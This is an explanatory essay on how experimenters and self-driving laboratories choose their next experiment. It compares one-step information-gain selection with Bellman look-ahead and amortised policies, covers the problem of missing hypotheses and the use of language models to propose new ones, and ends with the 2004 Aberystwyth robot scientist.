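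The experimenter solves the equation backwards. Nothing follows the last experiment, so one-step selection is optimal there. Once the experimenter knows the value of every state the last experiment might start from, they can choose the second-to-last experiment by adding that value to its immediate reward, then repeat this process back to the first experiment.

One-step selection can adapt each experiment to earlier results, but it leaves out the term Jₖ₊₁(x′), so it ignores the value of the later experiments that each choice makes possible. A batch can coordinate its experiments, but it has to fix every design d before seeing any outcome y, so it can't adapt to results.

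Solving the full equation is usually infeasible. With twelve possible tests, two possible results each and ten rounds, there are 24¹⁰ possible histories, or about 63 trillion. Many of these are equivalent in a problem as simple as the yeast one, but real experiments often have continuous settings and results, so the number of histories is infinite. Huan and Marzouk therefore approximate J with a formula fitted to simulated campaigns.

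In some problems, solving the full equation gives no better results than choosing every experiment in advance. Suppose a physicist hangs weights from a spring to find how far it stretches per gram. If the measurement errors follow the same bell curve for every weight, a heavier weight gives a more precise estimate, but the gain in precision does not depend on the measured values. The physicist can therefore choose all the weights beforehand and do just as well. Huan and Marzouk tested their method on a problem of this type because they could work out the best designs exactly. Their approximate policies scored between 0.74 and 0.78, and the true optimum was 0.78.

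### Three tests and two unknown bits

An invented example shows how one-step selection can go wrong. A drug either speeds up cell growth (T = 1) or slows it down (T = 0), with even odds. The laboratory has two unlabeled vials, one holding the drug and the other salt water. The drug is equally likely to be in vial 1 (K = 0) or vial 2 (K = 1), independently of T.

The laboratory has time for two tests and can choose from three:

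- Test A is a chemical analysis that shows which vial holds the drug. It reads K exactly.
- Test B treats some cells from each vial and shows which group grows faster. The vial 1 group grows faster if T and K differ, and the vial 2 group does if they match. Logicians call this combination T XOR K.
- Test C is a quick assay on an old, labelled scrap of the drug. It gives the right value of T 80% of the time, and its errors are independent from one run to the next.

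Test A alone gives no information about T, because the drug's location is no clue to its effect. Test B alone gives none either, because if the vial 1 group grows faster, it is equally likely that the drug is in vial 1 and speeds growth up or is in vial 2 and slows it down. Only test C has a positive score, so one-step selection runs C.

After one run of C, the laboratory is 80% sure of T, and its uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72. Tests A and B still score zero, so one-step selection runs C again. The two results agree 68% of the time, which leaves the laboratory 94% sure, with 0.32 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise they cancel out and the uncertainty returns to 1 bit. On average 0.54 bits remain, so the two runs together gain 0.46 bits. The laboratory's chance of naming the right answer is still 80% after the second run.

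The Bellman equation gives a different first choice, because it adds the value of the best second test:

| First test | Gain about T | Best second test | Gain from second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.28 | C | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Once the laboratory knows which vial holds the drug, the growth comparison reveals T with certainty. Looking two steps ahead is enough to find this plan, but one-step selection would never find it, however many tests the laboratory could run. It would keep choosing C, and would need thirteen runs to be right more than 99% of the time.

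A laboratory would do just as well without feedback if it listed "A, then B" in advance and ran B whatever A showed. A fixed list is the lowest of the four grades of planning described earlier, but it beats one-step selection here because whoever wrote it considered the two tests together.

Experimenters in real laboratories meet this pattern whenever they calibrate an instrument or run a control. A calibration gives no information about the sample, and a reading from an uncalibrated instrument may give very little, but the two together can be enough to answer the question.

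### Asking a different question

The laboratory could repair the example without solving a Bellman equation by changing the question from "What is T?" to "What are T and K?" The uncertainty is now 2 bits. Test A scores 1 bit because it settles K. Test B also scores 1 bit because it rules out two of the four combinations of T and K. Test C still scores only 0.28 bits. One-step selection therefore picks A or B first, and then the other, which is still worth a full bit. Together, the two results determine both T and K, which also answers the original question.

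Choosing a better question can therefore replace look-ahead. Researchers still need foresight, but they need it earlier, to realise that the missing labels matter, which is often easy for someone who knows the field. This is why experienced researchers treat an unknown calibration as part of the problem instead of ignoring it until they need it.

Adding irrelevant unknowns to the question can make things worse. Suppose the laboratory also wonders whether the freezer broke down last night, with even odds, and has a test D that settles this. If it adds the freezer to the question, tests A, B and D all score 1 bit. A laboratory that breaks ties at random will pick A and B as its two tests only a third of the time. Any other pair gives no information about T, so on average the laboratory gains a third of a bit about T, less than the 0.46 bits it gained from running C twice. One-step selection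 works on the enlarged question only if the question includes the unknowns that bear on T and no others.

### When one-step selection comes with a guarantee

Mathematicians have found conditions under which one-step selection cannot do much worse than the best plan. The main one is diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that earlier tests never make a later one more valuable. When this holds, a short proof bounds the loss from looking only one step ahead.

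If the laboratory can run k tests and returns diminish, one-step selection always gains at least 63% as much as the best possible set of k. At any point, running that whole set would close the gap between the laboratory's gain so far and the best total. Because returns diminish, at least one test in the set would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and one-step selection picks a test at least that good. After k tests, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is 25% for two tests, 35% for ten, and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

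This argument covers a batch of tests chosen one at a time without seeing any results. In *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause extended the 63% guarantee to experimenters who see each result before choosing again. The 63% is then measured against the best policy of any kind, including those that plan ahead. This requires a stronger condition. A test's expected benefit must never rise as results come in, whatever the results, and must never be negative.

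The vials break the condition because test B gives no information at the start but a full bit after test A. If the condition had held, one-step selection would have been guaranteed at least 75% of the best total with two tests, but it got 46%. It would do much worse if test C were right only 51% of the time, because it would still choose to run C twice and would gain less than a thousandth of a bit. The yeast laboratory's chemical test also breaks the condition, since four weeks of setting up make every later week more productive.

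Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk (2020) prove a result in *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* that explains why enlarging the question helped. Expected information gain has diminishing returns if the test results are independent once we know the answer to the question. When the question is only T, this condition fails, because someone who knows T could still use the result of A to work out the result of B. The condition holds when the question is T and K together, because the answer then determines the results of A and B, and the errors of C are independent.

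For problems that lack diminishing returns, Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk describe a guarantee that weakens as the problem departs further from diminishing returns. It depends partly on the ratio of the information that tests give separately to the information they give together. In the original version of the vials problem, A and B give no information separately and 1 bit together, so the ratio is zero and the guarantee disappears.

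Golovin and Krause's stronger condition can fail even in ordinary experiments with noisy results. Suppose a biologist is 90% sure that a drug works and can run an assay that is right 80% of the time. The assay has an expected information gain of 0.10 bits. If the result is unexpectedly negative, the biologist's confidence falls to 69%, and the expected gain from running the assay again rises to 0.24 bits. This increase violates the condition. Their guarantee fits other measures of progress better, such as the total probability of the hypotheses that noise-free tests have ruled out.

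One-step selection may do very well on problems that no theorem covers, so a missing guarantee is no evidence that it does badly. The only way to find out how well it does on these problems is to compare it with methods that look further ahead.

### What looking ahead has gained in practice

Huan and Marzouk tested their method on a simulated chemical leak. A vehicle moves along a line and takes two measurements to find where the leak started. The air is still until the first measurement, and then a strong wind carries the plume to the right. The score is the information gained about the source minus a penalty that grows with the distance driven.

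One-step selection usually drives left, towards the plume, to get the best possible first measurement. It then has to turn round and follow the plume as the wind blows the plume the other way. The look-ahead policy usually starts to the right, where it gets a poor first measurement but is well placed for the second. Over 1,000 simulated runs it scored 0.15 on average, against 0.07 for one-step selection, with a standard error of 0.02 for each.

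One score is about double the other only because both include a fixed penalty of 0.2, which applies whatever the policy does. Without the penalty, the scores are 0.35 and 0.27. Huan and Marzouk also say they chose the wind to show the advantage of planning. A batch of experiments designed in advance could have allowed for the wind too, since it was known beforehand.

They then gave the vehicle a more precise sensor that it could use only if the first measurement had narrowed the source down enough. The look-ahead policy now drove left first, despite a larger penalty, because a good first measurement might make the better sensor available. It qualified for the sensor in about 55% of runs and scored 0.26 on average, while the best batch design qualified in 8% and scored 0.15. Planning and feedback both mattered here, since the sensor's availability depended on the first result.

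Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019) used more practical test problems in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*. Nonmyopic means looking more than one step ahead. Their main task was to find the highest point of an unknown function with a limited number of measurements, for example to find the settings that make a machine-learning program most accurate. This differs from Lindley's aim because the experimenter wants a good result and may not care about the rest of the function. The usual one-step rule, which some self-driving laboratories also use, chooses the point with the largest expected improvement over the best value found so far.

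The program looks ahead with little computation. At each round it works out the best batch of several measurements to run next, runs only one of them, and then starts again with the new result. This would work immediately on the three vial tests. The best pair is A and B, so the program would run one of them, and one-step selection would then find the other.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on seven functions from real applications, mostly tuning machine-learning programs and controlling a simulated robot that pushes objects. They measured how much of the distance from the starting value to the true maximum each method covered, averaging over 50 runs.

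| Method | Average over seven functions | Support vector machine | Robot pushing, four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Nine look-ahead variants | 0.806 to 0.836 | 0.834 to 0.940 | 0.695 to 0.786 |

Looking ahead gained between three and six percentage points on average. Much of the gain came from one problem, tuning a support vector machine, a program that sorts data into classes. On the four-setting robot problem, four of the nine look-ahead variants did worse than one-step selection, and the same happened with one of the neural networks.

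Looking further ahead did not reliably help. The variant that planned batches of eight had the lowest average of the nine, and a method that looked only two steps ahead scored best. Jiang and colleagues plausibly explain that full look-ahead is best if the program's model of the function is perfect. But the model is always somewhat wrong, and a long plan depends on it more heavily. They cite a study by Yue and Al Kontar in which a program that could choose its own planning distance most often chose two steps.

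Looking ahead helped more when Jiang and colleagues estimated the total area under a function, a task closer to answering a question than to finding the best option. The typical error was 6.8% for a one-step rule that always measured where the function was most uncertain, and between 3.7% and 5.6% for the look-ahead methods. On some of the functions, though, the one-step rule did as well as the others.

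### Policies trained in advance

Looking ahead takes a great deal of computing, and an experimenter may not have time to do it between measurements. An alternative is to do most of the computing before the experiments begin. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to choose the next experiment from all the experiments and results so far. Running the network takes milliseconds. Statisticians call this amortisation, because the computation in one long training session is spread over many quick decisions later.

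The network trains on simulated campaigns. The computer draws a possible truth at random, such as one of the four combinations of T and K. The network chooses an experiment, the computer simulates a result, and the network chooses again until the budget runs out. The computer then scores the whole campaign by how much information it produced and adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so Foster and colleagues used a faster approximation.

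The score covers the whole campaign, so the network can learn to make a first choice that helps only later. Suppose we trained a network on the vials, with two tests per campaign and a score for information about T. At first it would choose more or less at random. Sometimes it would run both A and B, and those campaigns would score higher than any others. After enough training it would always run one of these and then the other.

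In the laboratory, the trained network would output "A" when given an empty record and "B" when given a record containing A. It would do this without search, so it would not calculate that A makes B useful or compare A with C. It would work much as AlphaFold does, except that its output would decide what data it received next. All the comparing of consequences would have happened during training, on simulated results, and people would have fixed the list of experiments, the number of rounds and the score.

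So a system can behave as though it looks ahead without doing so while it works, which is a difficulty for the consequentialism thesis. A defender could reply that the network's choices are good only because it has absorbed the results of a search. That is correct, but the finished network cannot search for new ways to raise its score.

In 2022, Tom Blau and colleagues developed a related method that treats experimental design as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to people using a computer mouse. The aim was to estimate personal characteristics, such as how unsteady someone's movements are, from as few clicks as possible. In each experiment, the person clicked on a target, and the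 learned policy chose the position and size of the next one.

Keurulainen and colleagues first trained a model that could imitate users with any combination of characteristics, and then trained a policy by letting it experiment on imitation users whose characteristics were already known. They explain that experiments are still needed with a model of all possible users, because it can imitate a particular person only once it has that person's characteristics, which the experiments are meant to find.

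A policy trained in advance is only as good as its practice. Huan and Marzouk's method also does most of its computation beforehand, and they once deliberately gave it badly chosen practice runs. In a version of the chemical leak with four measurements, the first policy scored −1.20. After practice on campaigns generated by that policy, the score rose to 0.65, and further rounds brought it to about 0.7. A policy also has no way to recalculate if something happens in the laboratory that the simulation left out. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites a later method, Step-DAD, which its developers describe as only "semi-amortized".

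Iollo, Heinkelé and colleagues (2024) compared Blau's trained policy with PASOA, a one-step method that recalculates after every result. The task was to find two hidden sources in a plane by measuring the strength of their combined signal at 30 points. PASOA represents the current probabilities with a large set of sample answers, moves and reweights them after each measurement, and then chooses the point with the highest expected information gain. Over 100 repeats, it gained about 30% more information than Blau's policy, by a measure that gives a lower limit on the true gain. It also did better on a second task, working out a person's preferences by asking them to compare baskets of goods.

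Iollo and colleagues conclude that accurate probabilities seem to matter more than planning several steps ahead. One of their comparisons supports this, since PASOA did better than another method that also looked one step ahead but used cruder probabilities.

Still, the result reflects the limits of approximate planning more than those of planning itself. If the model is right, an exact solution of the Bellman equation can never do worse on average than one-step selection, because it is the best of all possible policies, including one-step selection. Blau's policy did worse because training had produced an imperfect policy and because it did not recalculate the probabilities as results came in. After about ten hours of training on this task, however, it could choose an experiment almost instantly, whereas PASOA has to compute during the campaign. Iollo and colleagues used standard test problems,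 and they expect PASOA to lose some of its advantage when the unknown has many dimensions and the probabilities become hard to estimate.

Their conclusion also depends on the kind of problem. When an experimenter is looking for hidden sources, almost any sensible measurement gives some information, and the next one can build on it. The laboratory with the unlabelled vials knows the exact probabilities at every stage, but one-step selection still leads it to run test C twice.

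## What changes when the right hypothesis is not yet on the list?

The laboratory with the two unlabelled vials could calculate everything because its list of possibilities was complete. Researchers rarely start with a complete list. Somebody has to supply the hypothesis space, the set of answers that a system can represent and test. Expected information gain measures only how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty among those answers. If the right answer is missing, a system that chooses experiments this way can become certain of a wrong one.

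### Growing certain of a wrong answer

Suppose biologists have two hypotheses about how a drug acts on infected cells, and consider them equally likely. If the first is right, 30% of treated cells recover, and if the second is right, 70% do. In fact the drug works in a way nobody has thought of, and 55% of cells recover.

Each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% account by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. If exactly 55% of the cells recover at every stage, the biologists' beliefs change as follows.

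| Cells treated | Cells recovered | Probability of the 70% account | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 20 | 11 | 84% | 0.62 bits |
| 60 | 33 | 99.4% | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 55 | 99.98% | 0.003 bits |

This campaign is a great success by the information score, since it has removed nearly all of the original one bit of uncertainty. More data would only make the biologists more confident, because any true recovery rate above 50% eventually shifts the odds towards the 70% hypothesis.

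A simple check would expose the mistake, because if the 70% account were right, 55 or fewer recoveries in 100 cells would happen only about once in a thousand attempts. Bayes' rule does not include this check. It only compares the listed hypotheses with one another and does not test whether any of them fits the data. When the right hypothesis is missing from the list, statisticians call the problem model misspecification, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines as the case where no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the true output.

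The biologists could have reserved some probability for "something else", but they would then have had to decide what it predicts. Here they could treat every recovery rate as equally likely, which makes every count from 0 to 100 equally likely. The chance of exactly 55 recoveries is then 1 in 101, against about 1 in 1,800 on the 70% account. If they had given "something else" a 10% chance at the start, the result would have raised that to about 80%. This works because every rival account must predict some recovery rate. When the missing idea is a new kind of particle or crystal, nobody can say in advance what it predicts.

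In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and that Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for it 29 years after the observation. Someone who had assigned all their probability to periodic crystals would have had none left for the structure he had found, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, whatever the evidence.

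A missing hypothesis also distorts the choice of experiments. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that a system can get stuck repeating similar experiments because it accounts for uncertainty within the model but not about whether the model is right. The paper's extreme example is fitting a straight line, where the most informative measurements about the line are always at the two ends of the range.

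Suppose a laboratory assumes that an enzyme's activity changes linearly with temperature between 20°C and 60°C, and has ten measurements to make. Putting five at each end cuts the variance of the estimated slope by about 60% compared with spacing them evenly, so that design has a higher information score. But an enzyme's activity usually peaks at some temperature and falls above it. If the true activity is 10 units at 20°C, 90 at 40°C and 14 at 60°C, the laboratory will conclude that activity rises by 0.1 units per degree and predict 12 units at 40°C. Its data won't contradict this, because it measured at only two temperatures and a straight line can pass through any two points.

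Moving one of the ten measurements to 40°C would reveal the error and add only about 12% to the variance of the slope, but the information score does not reward this change. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) therefore proposes extra scores, including one that favours experiments likely to detect a failing model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) designs experiments for the worst-case true process within a fixed distance of the assumed one. These methods help an experimenter guard against a wrong model, but they do not generate the missing hypothesis.

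### Where new hypotheses come from

The philosopher Karl Popper held that there is no logic to having a new idea, only to testing it. Herbert Simon, one of the designers of the BACON programs, disagreed. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) he argued that people find hypotheses much as they solve puzzles. They search a space of possibilities too large to try one by one, using heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. BACON's rule of trying a ratio when two quantities rise together is one such heuristic.

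Searching like this can take great skill without involving any choice of experiments. BACON compared formulas but did not affect the data it received. KEKADA, a later program by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, did choose experiments. It imitated the research by which Hans Krebs found how the liver makes urea, and one of its heuristics was to look for the cause of a surprising result. This is roughly one-step selection, since each result suggests the next experiment. In both cases, though, people had built the space that the program searched.

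In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar taught twenty university students to program BigTrak, a toy tank that followed a list of instructions such as moving forward, turning and firing. The students then wrote programs and watched how the tank behaved to find out what an unexplained key marked RPT did, thinking aloud as they worked.

Most students first guessed that the number typed after RPT set how many times to repeat something. It actually set how many of the preceding instructions to repeat, and the tank repeated them once. After "forward, left, fire, RPT 2", a student might expect the tank to run the whole program twice more, but it would only turn left and fire again. Some experiments, such as "fire, RPT 1", could not reveal the mistake because the tank would fire one extra time under either rule.

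Nineteen of the twenty students found the answer, and Klahr and Dunbar sorted all twenty into two groups. Seven "Theorists" thought of the right kind of rule by searching their memory, and then tested it. Thirteen "Experimenters" ran programs, often with no hypothesis in mind, until the tank's behaviour suggested one. The Theorists needed about half as many experiments. In a second study, students who had to list possible rules before touching the tank solved the problem faster than students in the first study had.

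Klahr and Dunbar concluded that discovery involves searching two spaces together, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. An experiment can test a hypothesis or suggest one. Expected information gain covers only the testing, because it requires hypotheses the experimenter already has. In their study, students wrote programs for BigTrak, a small toy, to discover one hidden rule. The experiments were quick and none made a later one easier, so the students had little reason to plan beyond the next program. The toy is also an easy case, and the study doesn't show how people plan a research campaign that takes years.

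In *Entering New Fields* (1997), the historian Friedrich Steinle described professional scientists working without a theory to test. Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle, and no existing theory accounted for the effect. In the months that followed, André-Marie Ampère varied the position of the needle around the wire and looked for regularities. He could state the rule only with a new idea, the "left" and "right" of a current, as they would seem to a person lying along the wire. Steinle calls this exploratory experimentation. It aims to find out which conditions matter and which concepts describe them, and it is common when a field is new.

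Varying one condition at a time is close to working through a fixed list. But Ampère also built an instrument that cancelled the Earth's magnetic pull on the needle. He learned nothing from the instrument by itself, but it made all his later readings clearer. Building it was look-ahead planning, like calibrating an instrument. He could see that it would be useful without knowing what he would find.

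Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe game-playing programs that earn a reward for taking actions whose consequences they cannot yet predict. These programs learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores. The reward doesn't depend on a list of hypotheses, so it can guide a system before anyone has one. But it is a crude substitute for scientific curiosity, because a program that seeks only unpredictability would keep watching coin tosses, which never become predictable.

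### A program that adds to its own list

Recent systems use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to propose the missing hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which the language model suggests possible laws as formulas or small simulations, while ordinary statistical software does all the arithmetic and chooses the experiments.

In the chemistry version, the program tries to find the law that gives a reaction's speed from seven settings, such as temperature, acidity and the amount of enzyme.

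1. It starts with three measurements and nine textbook laws, and asks the language model for up to twelve more.
2. It fits each law's adjustable constants to the data, then gives each law a weight. A law gains weight by fitting well and loses it for having many constants. With 25 measurements, each additional constant divides the weight by five unless it improves the fit.
3. It searches for the settings at which the laws disagree most, counting heavily weighted laws for more, and runs that experiment.
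4. It refits every law. If the best one still has a large typical error, it shows the language model where the current laws go wrong and asks for six new ones.
5. It drops the lowest-weighted laws, keeping at most 24, or only six once one law has most of the weight and fits well. Then it returns to step 3.

Disagreement means the weighted variance of the laws' predictions. If a law with a weight of 0.6 predicts a speed of 10 and one with a weight of 0.4 predicts 20, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10², or 24. If both predict 15, the variance is zero. Murphy uses this variance as a quick approximation to the expected information gain about which law is right. The program selects one experiment at a time, without planning ahead.

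Murphy tested the program on 57 simulated reactions. Nine followed textbook laws already on the list, and the other 48 combined mechanisms in ways that were not on it. A run passed if the proposed law predicted results in new settings accurately enough. After 25 measurements, the program passed in 78% of runs, compared with 16% for LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system that combines a language model with automatic formula search. The original tests of LLM-AutoSciLab used more measurements, so the comparison favors Murphy's program.

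A copy of the program that could use only the nine textbook laws gives a more useful comparison for missing hypotheses. After 15 measurements, both versions passed every time on the nine reactions that followed those laws, but the version with a language model passed about 40 percentage points more often on the other 48. With the same fitting method, choosing settings by disagreement also cut the error on twelve of the reactions to about a third of what random settings gave.

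The program could pass without finding the true law. In one example, it found the right formula but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, and still predicted well. In another, the true speed kept rising with the amount of starting material, but the program chose a law in which the speed levels off, and it failed a test that the earlier system passed. Murphy claims only that the program predicts new experiments accurately, not that it recovers the true mechanism.

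Two harder tests also used simulations. In one, the program chose meals and insulin doses for thirty virtual diabetic patients. After six trials per patient, it predicted glucose better than the alternatives but only matched much simpler methods on insulin levels. In the other, it had to work out an unknown electrical mechanism in a simulated nerve cell. The test cells behaved somewhat randomly, and a version of the program that assumed they were predictable did far worse. In a separate demonstration with two candidate mechanisms, a calculation that ignored the randomness strongly favored the wrong one when the cell was noisy enough. This resembles the drug example, except that here both candidates wrongly assumed the cell was predictable.

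The program's safeguards have gaps, several of which Murphy describes. It reserves no probability for laws that nobody has proposed, and it may discard a law that would have been useful later. It also requests new laws only when the existing ones fit the collected data badly. For the enzyme that works best at 40°C, if the list held only straight lines, they would fit the ends of the range perfectly and agree about the middle. Step 3 would then never choose a measurement in the middle, and step 4 would never request new laws. In Murphy's tests, the language model's varied proposals made this less likely, since a single curved law on the list would create disagreement about the middle.

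Another weakness is that the language model sees the data before it proposes laws and the ranges of their constants. In the drug example, a biologist who looked at the 55 recoveries and then proposed a 55% account would find that the data favored it over the 70% account by 146 to 1. Much of that advantage comes from choosing the number to fit the data. The usual remedy, which Murphy suggests for the ranges, is to judge a new proposal only on data collected after it was made.

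*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) takes a stricter view, that AI agents may inspect data and explain methods but should not supply causal links, prior assumptions or conclusions. The worry is that a language model may propose a link because the words often appear together in texts. Murphy's arrangement handles this fairly well for the laws themselves, because a proposed law that fits the data badly soon loses weight. The objection applies more strongly to the ranges, which do act as prior assumptions.

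### When different models propose the same ideas

A language model can add only the hypotheses it is likely to produce. If models from different companies tended to propose different hypotheses, a laboratory could get a wider list by consulting several of them. Bisht and colleagues tested this with twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, including four that anyone can download.

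The researchers used 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. In one task, the models received a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out its hypothesis, so similar answers were to be expected. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it. Each model gave ten answers per paper in each task. The researchers converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the answers were, with a score of 1 for identical answers.

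On the open-ended task, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64 for the materials papers, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Bisht and colleagues also estimated that ten hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science, while ten from ten different models contained about 3.6. In biology, the estimates were 2.6 and 3.1.

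Consulting ten models instead of one added less than one idea per paper. Some of the similarity between proposals must come from the task, since any two proposals for extending the same paper share its subject and vocabulary. The comparison is between models, so it does not show how much ten scientists would have differed after reading the same paper. Bisht and colleagues blame the similarity on a stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Their results fit that explanation, but the models also learned from much the same texts, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

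If the models all miss the same hypothesis, their agreement is no evidence that the list is complete. A laboratory would probably get more variety by asking the models for hypotheses that contradict a stated assumption, or by running an exploratory experiment and showing them something none of them had read about. The experiment tested neither approach.

### Which ideas are worth pursuing?

A long list of hypotheses creates a different problem, because nobody can test them all. Philosophers distinguish whether an idea is probably true from whether it is worth working on. Charles Peirce pointed out in the nineteenth century that an unlikely hypothesis may deserve to go first if it takes very little time or money to test. Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they do not yet accept, for example because it is solving problems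 quickly.

Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* applies this to AI. Most systems so far, such as AlphaFold, have carried out tasks for people who had already decided what to look for. Newer ones recommend questions, and Khosrowi says they help set science's agenda. One of his examples is SciMuse, which Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn built with a language model. More than a hundred research group leaders rated how interesting 4,400 of its ideas were, and nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained other programs to predict the ratings.

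Predicting ratings is prediction in the narrow sense, so a system could choose research questions without planning, by listing ideas and picking the one with the highest predicted rating. Its choice would reflect the goals of the scientists who gave the ratings. Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion admit that even with thousands of rated ideas, they cannot yet explain what makes one interesting.

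Other recommenders predict which topics researchers will study next. Khosrowi points out that these learn from research that somebody funded, finished and published, which leaves out ideas that were promising but unlikely to be pursued. If funders then back the topics that a recommender predicts will grow, those topics will grow, and the recommender will look accurate whether or not the topics were good choices.

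### Do goals enter only with the question?

Current practice gives some support to the view that goals enter science through the choice of question and that everything afterwards is technique. Bisht and colleagues use the example of solid materials for batteries, where a program can search for whichever property people name. Before the program starts, people choose whether to name conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture, depending on what is holding batteries back and what laboratories can test. Krenn and Champion expect humans to go on setting the "grand directions" even when artificial scientists can work independently.

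But goals also affect how experiments are scored. Murphy describes the value of information, which is how much a result is expected to improve a later decision. Expected information gain is the special case where the decision is to report how likely each hypothesis is. Suppose a doctor will use the drug if it helps more than a quarter of infected cells. Both accounts on the original list predict that it will, so an experiment to tell them apart is worth nothing to the doctor, although it is worth up to one bit to the biologists. Their goals lead to different experiments even though the question is the same.

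Bisht and colleagues argue that no single fixed score can capture a real investigation, because what researchers learn changes what they want to know. A material that performs much worse in the laboratory than in simulation is a failure if the aim is a better battery, but the result may be very useful if the researchers decide to find out what the simulation left out.

Sometimes nobody chooses the question on its merits. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by almost 5% as AI use spreads. Bisht and colleagues think researchers drift towards questions with plenty of data and an easy measure of success. The correlation doesn't show that AI tools caused the narrowing, but this explanation is plausible, and it could happen without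 anyone intending it.

Whether a system chooses its own question is also a poor guide to how much it plans. A program like SciMuse can suggest what a whole institute should study and only print a list. A system given the yeast laboratory's fixed question could still pursue open-ended goals if nothing limited it to growth tests.

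## How do self-driving laboratories choose the next experiment?

Designers of self-driving laboratories usually impose limits of this kind, and they also write the rule that picks each experiment. The rule is software, so anyone who reads the code can see how far ahead it plans. This is much harder to tell for a human scientist or a laboratory steered by a language model.

### A rule that counts the cost

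Ross King's group in Aberystwyth, Wales, reported the first test of a robot scientist in 2004. People often call this machine Adam, but Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, date Adam to the end of 2005. The simpler 2004 machine mixed yeast with broth and measured the growth, while people carried the plates in and out of the incubator.

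The robot's task was to match yeast genes to the enzymes they make for the chain of reactions that produces the amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine. Biologists already knew the correct matches, so they could check the robot's answers. The robot had a description of the reactions in formal logic, in which a strain of yeast can grow only if working reactions lead from the nutrients in its broth to all three amino acids.

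*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives an example of the reasoning. A yeast strain without the gene ARO7 does not grow in a basic broth. Adding chorismate does not help, but adding prephenate does. Yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, so the missing enzyme must catalyze that step. Adding phenylpyruvate, which yeast makes from prephenate, does not help because it leads to phenylalanine but not tyrosine.

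The robot had eight strains, each lacking one gene, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs, which gave 45 possible tests per strain. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* explains that the robot could test four strains every two days, so running all 360 tests would have taken about six months. The team limited the robot to five rounds of tests.

The nutrients also differed enormously in price. On a scale where the cheapest cost 10, the dearest, phosphoenolpyruvate, cost 9,375. The designers therefore wanted the robot to find the right hypothesis for the least money, and they wrote down what that would mean. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, give the formula:

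EC(H, T) = min over t of [ Cₜ + p(t) × EC(H⁺, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H⁻, T − t) ]

EC is the lowest expected cost of identifying the right hypothesis in a set H with the available tests T. Cₜ is the cost of test t, and p(t) is the probability that its result is positive. H⁺ and H⁻ are the hypotheses that remain after a positive and a negative result, respectively. The equation for EC is a Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards, and it is usually infeasible to solve exactly.

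So the robot estimated the cost of everything after the next test by multiplying the number of further tests it would probably need by the average price of a test. The number of tests comes from information theory. Each test has two possible results, so separating eight equally likely hypotheses takes about three tests, and separating four takes two.

Suppose eight candidate enzymes are equally likely and most tests cost £10. One test costs £6 and splits the eight into two groups of four. Another costs £2 and can only confirm or exclude a single enzyme. After the £6 test, the robot would need about two more tests, so the estimated total is 6 + 2 × 10, or £26. The £2 test has a one in eight chance of identifying the enzyme. Otherwise seven remain, which takes up to three more tests, so the estimated total is 2 + ⅞ × 3 × 10, or about £28. The robot runs the £6 test because its estimated total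 is lower.

If every test costs the same, the rule is almost the same as choosing by expected information gain. It looks one experiment ahead and roughly estimates the cost of the rest from the remaining uncertainty alone, so it could not account for the value of a calibration, or of finding out which vial holds the drug. This mattered little here because every permitted experiment was a growth test and none of them made another one work better.

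### How well the rule did

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the robot's rule for choosing experiments cut costs threefold compared with always running the cheapest remaining test, and a hundredfold compared with choosing tests at random.

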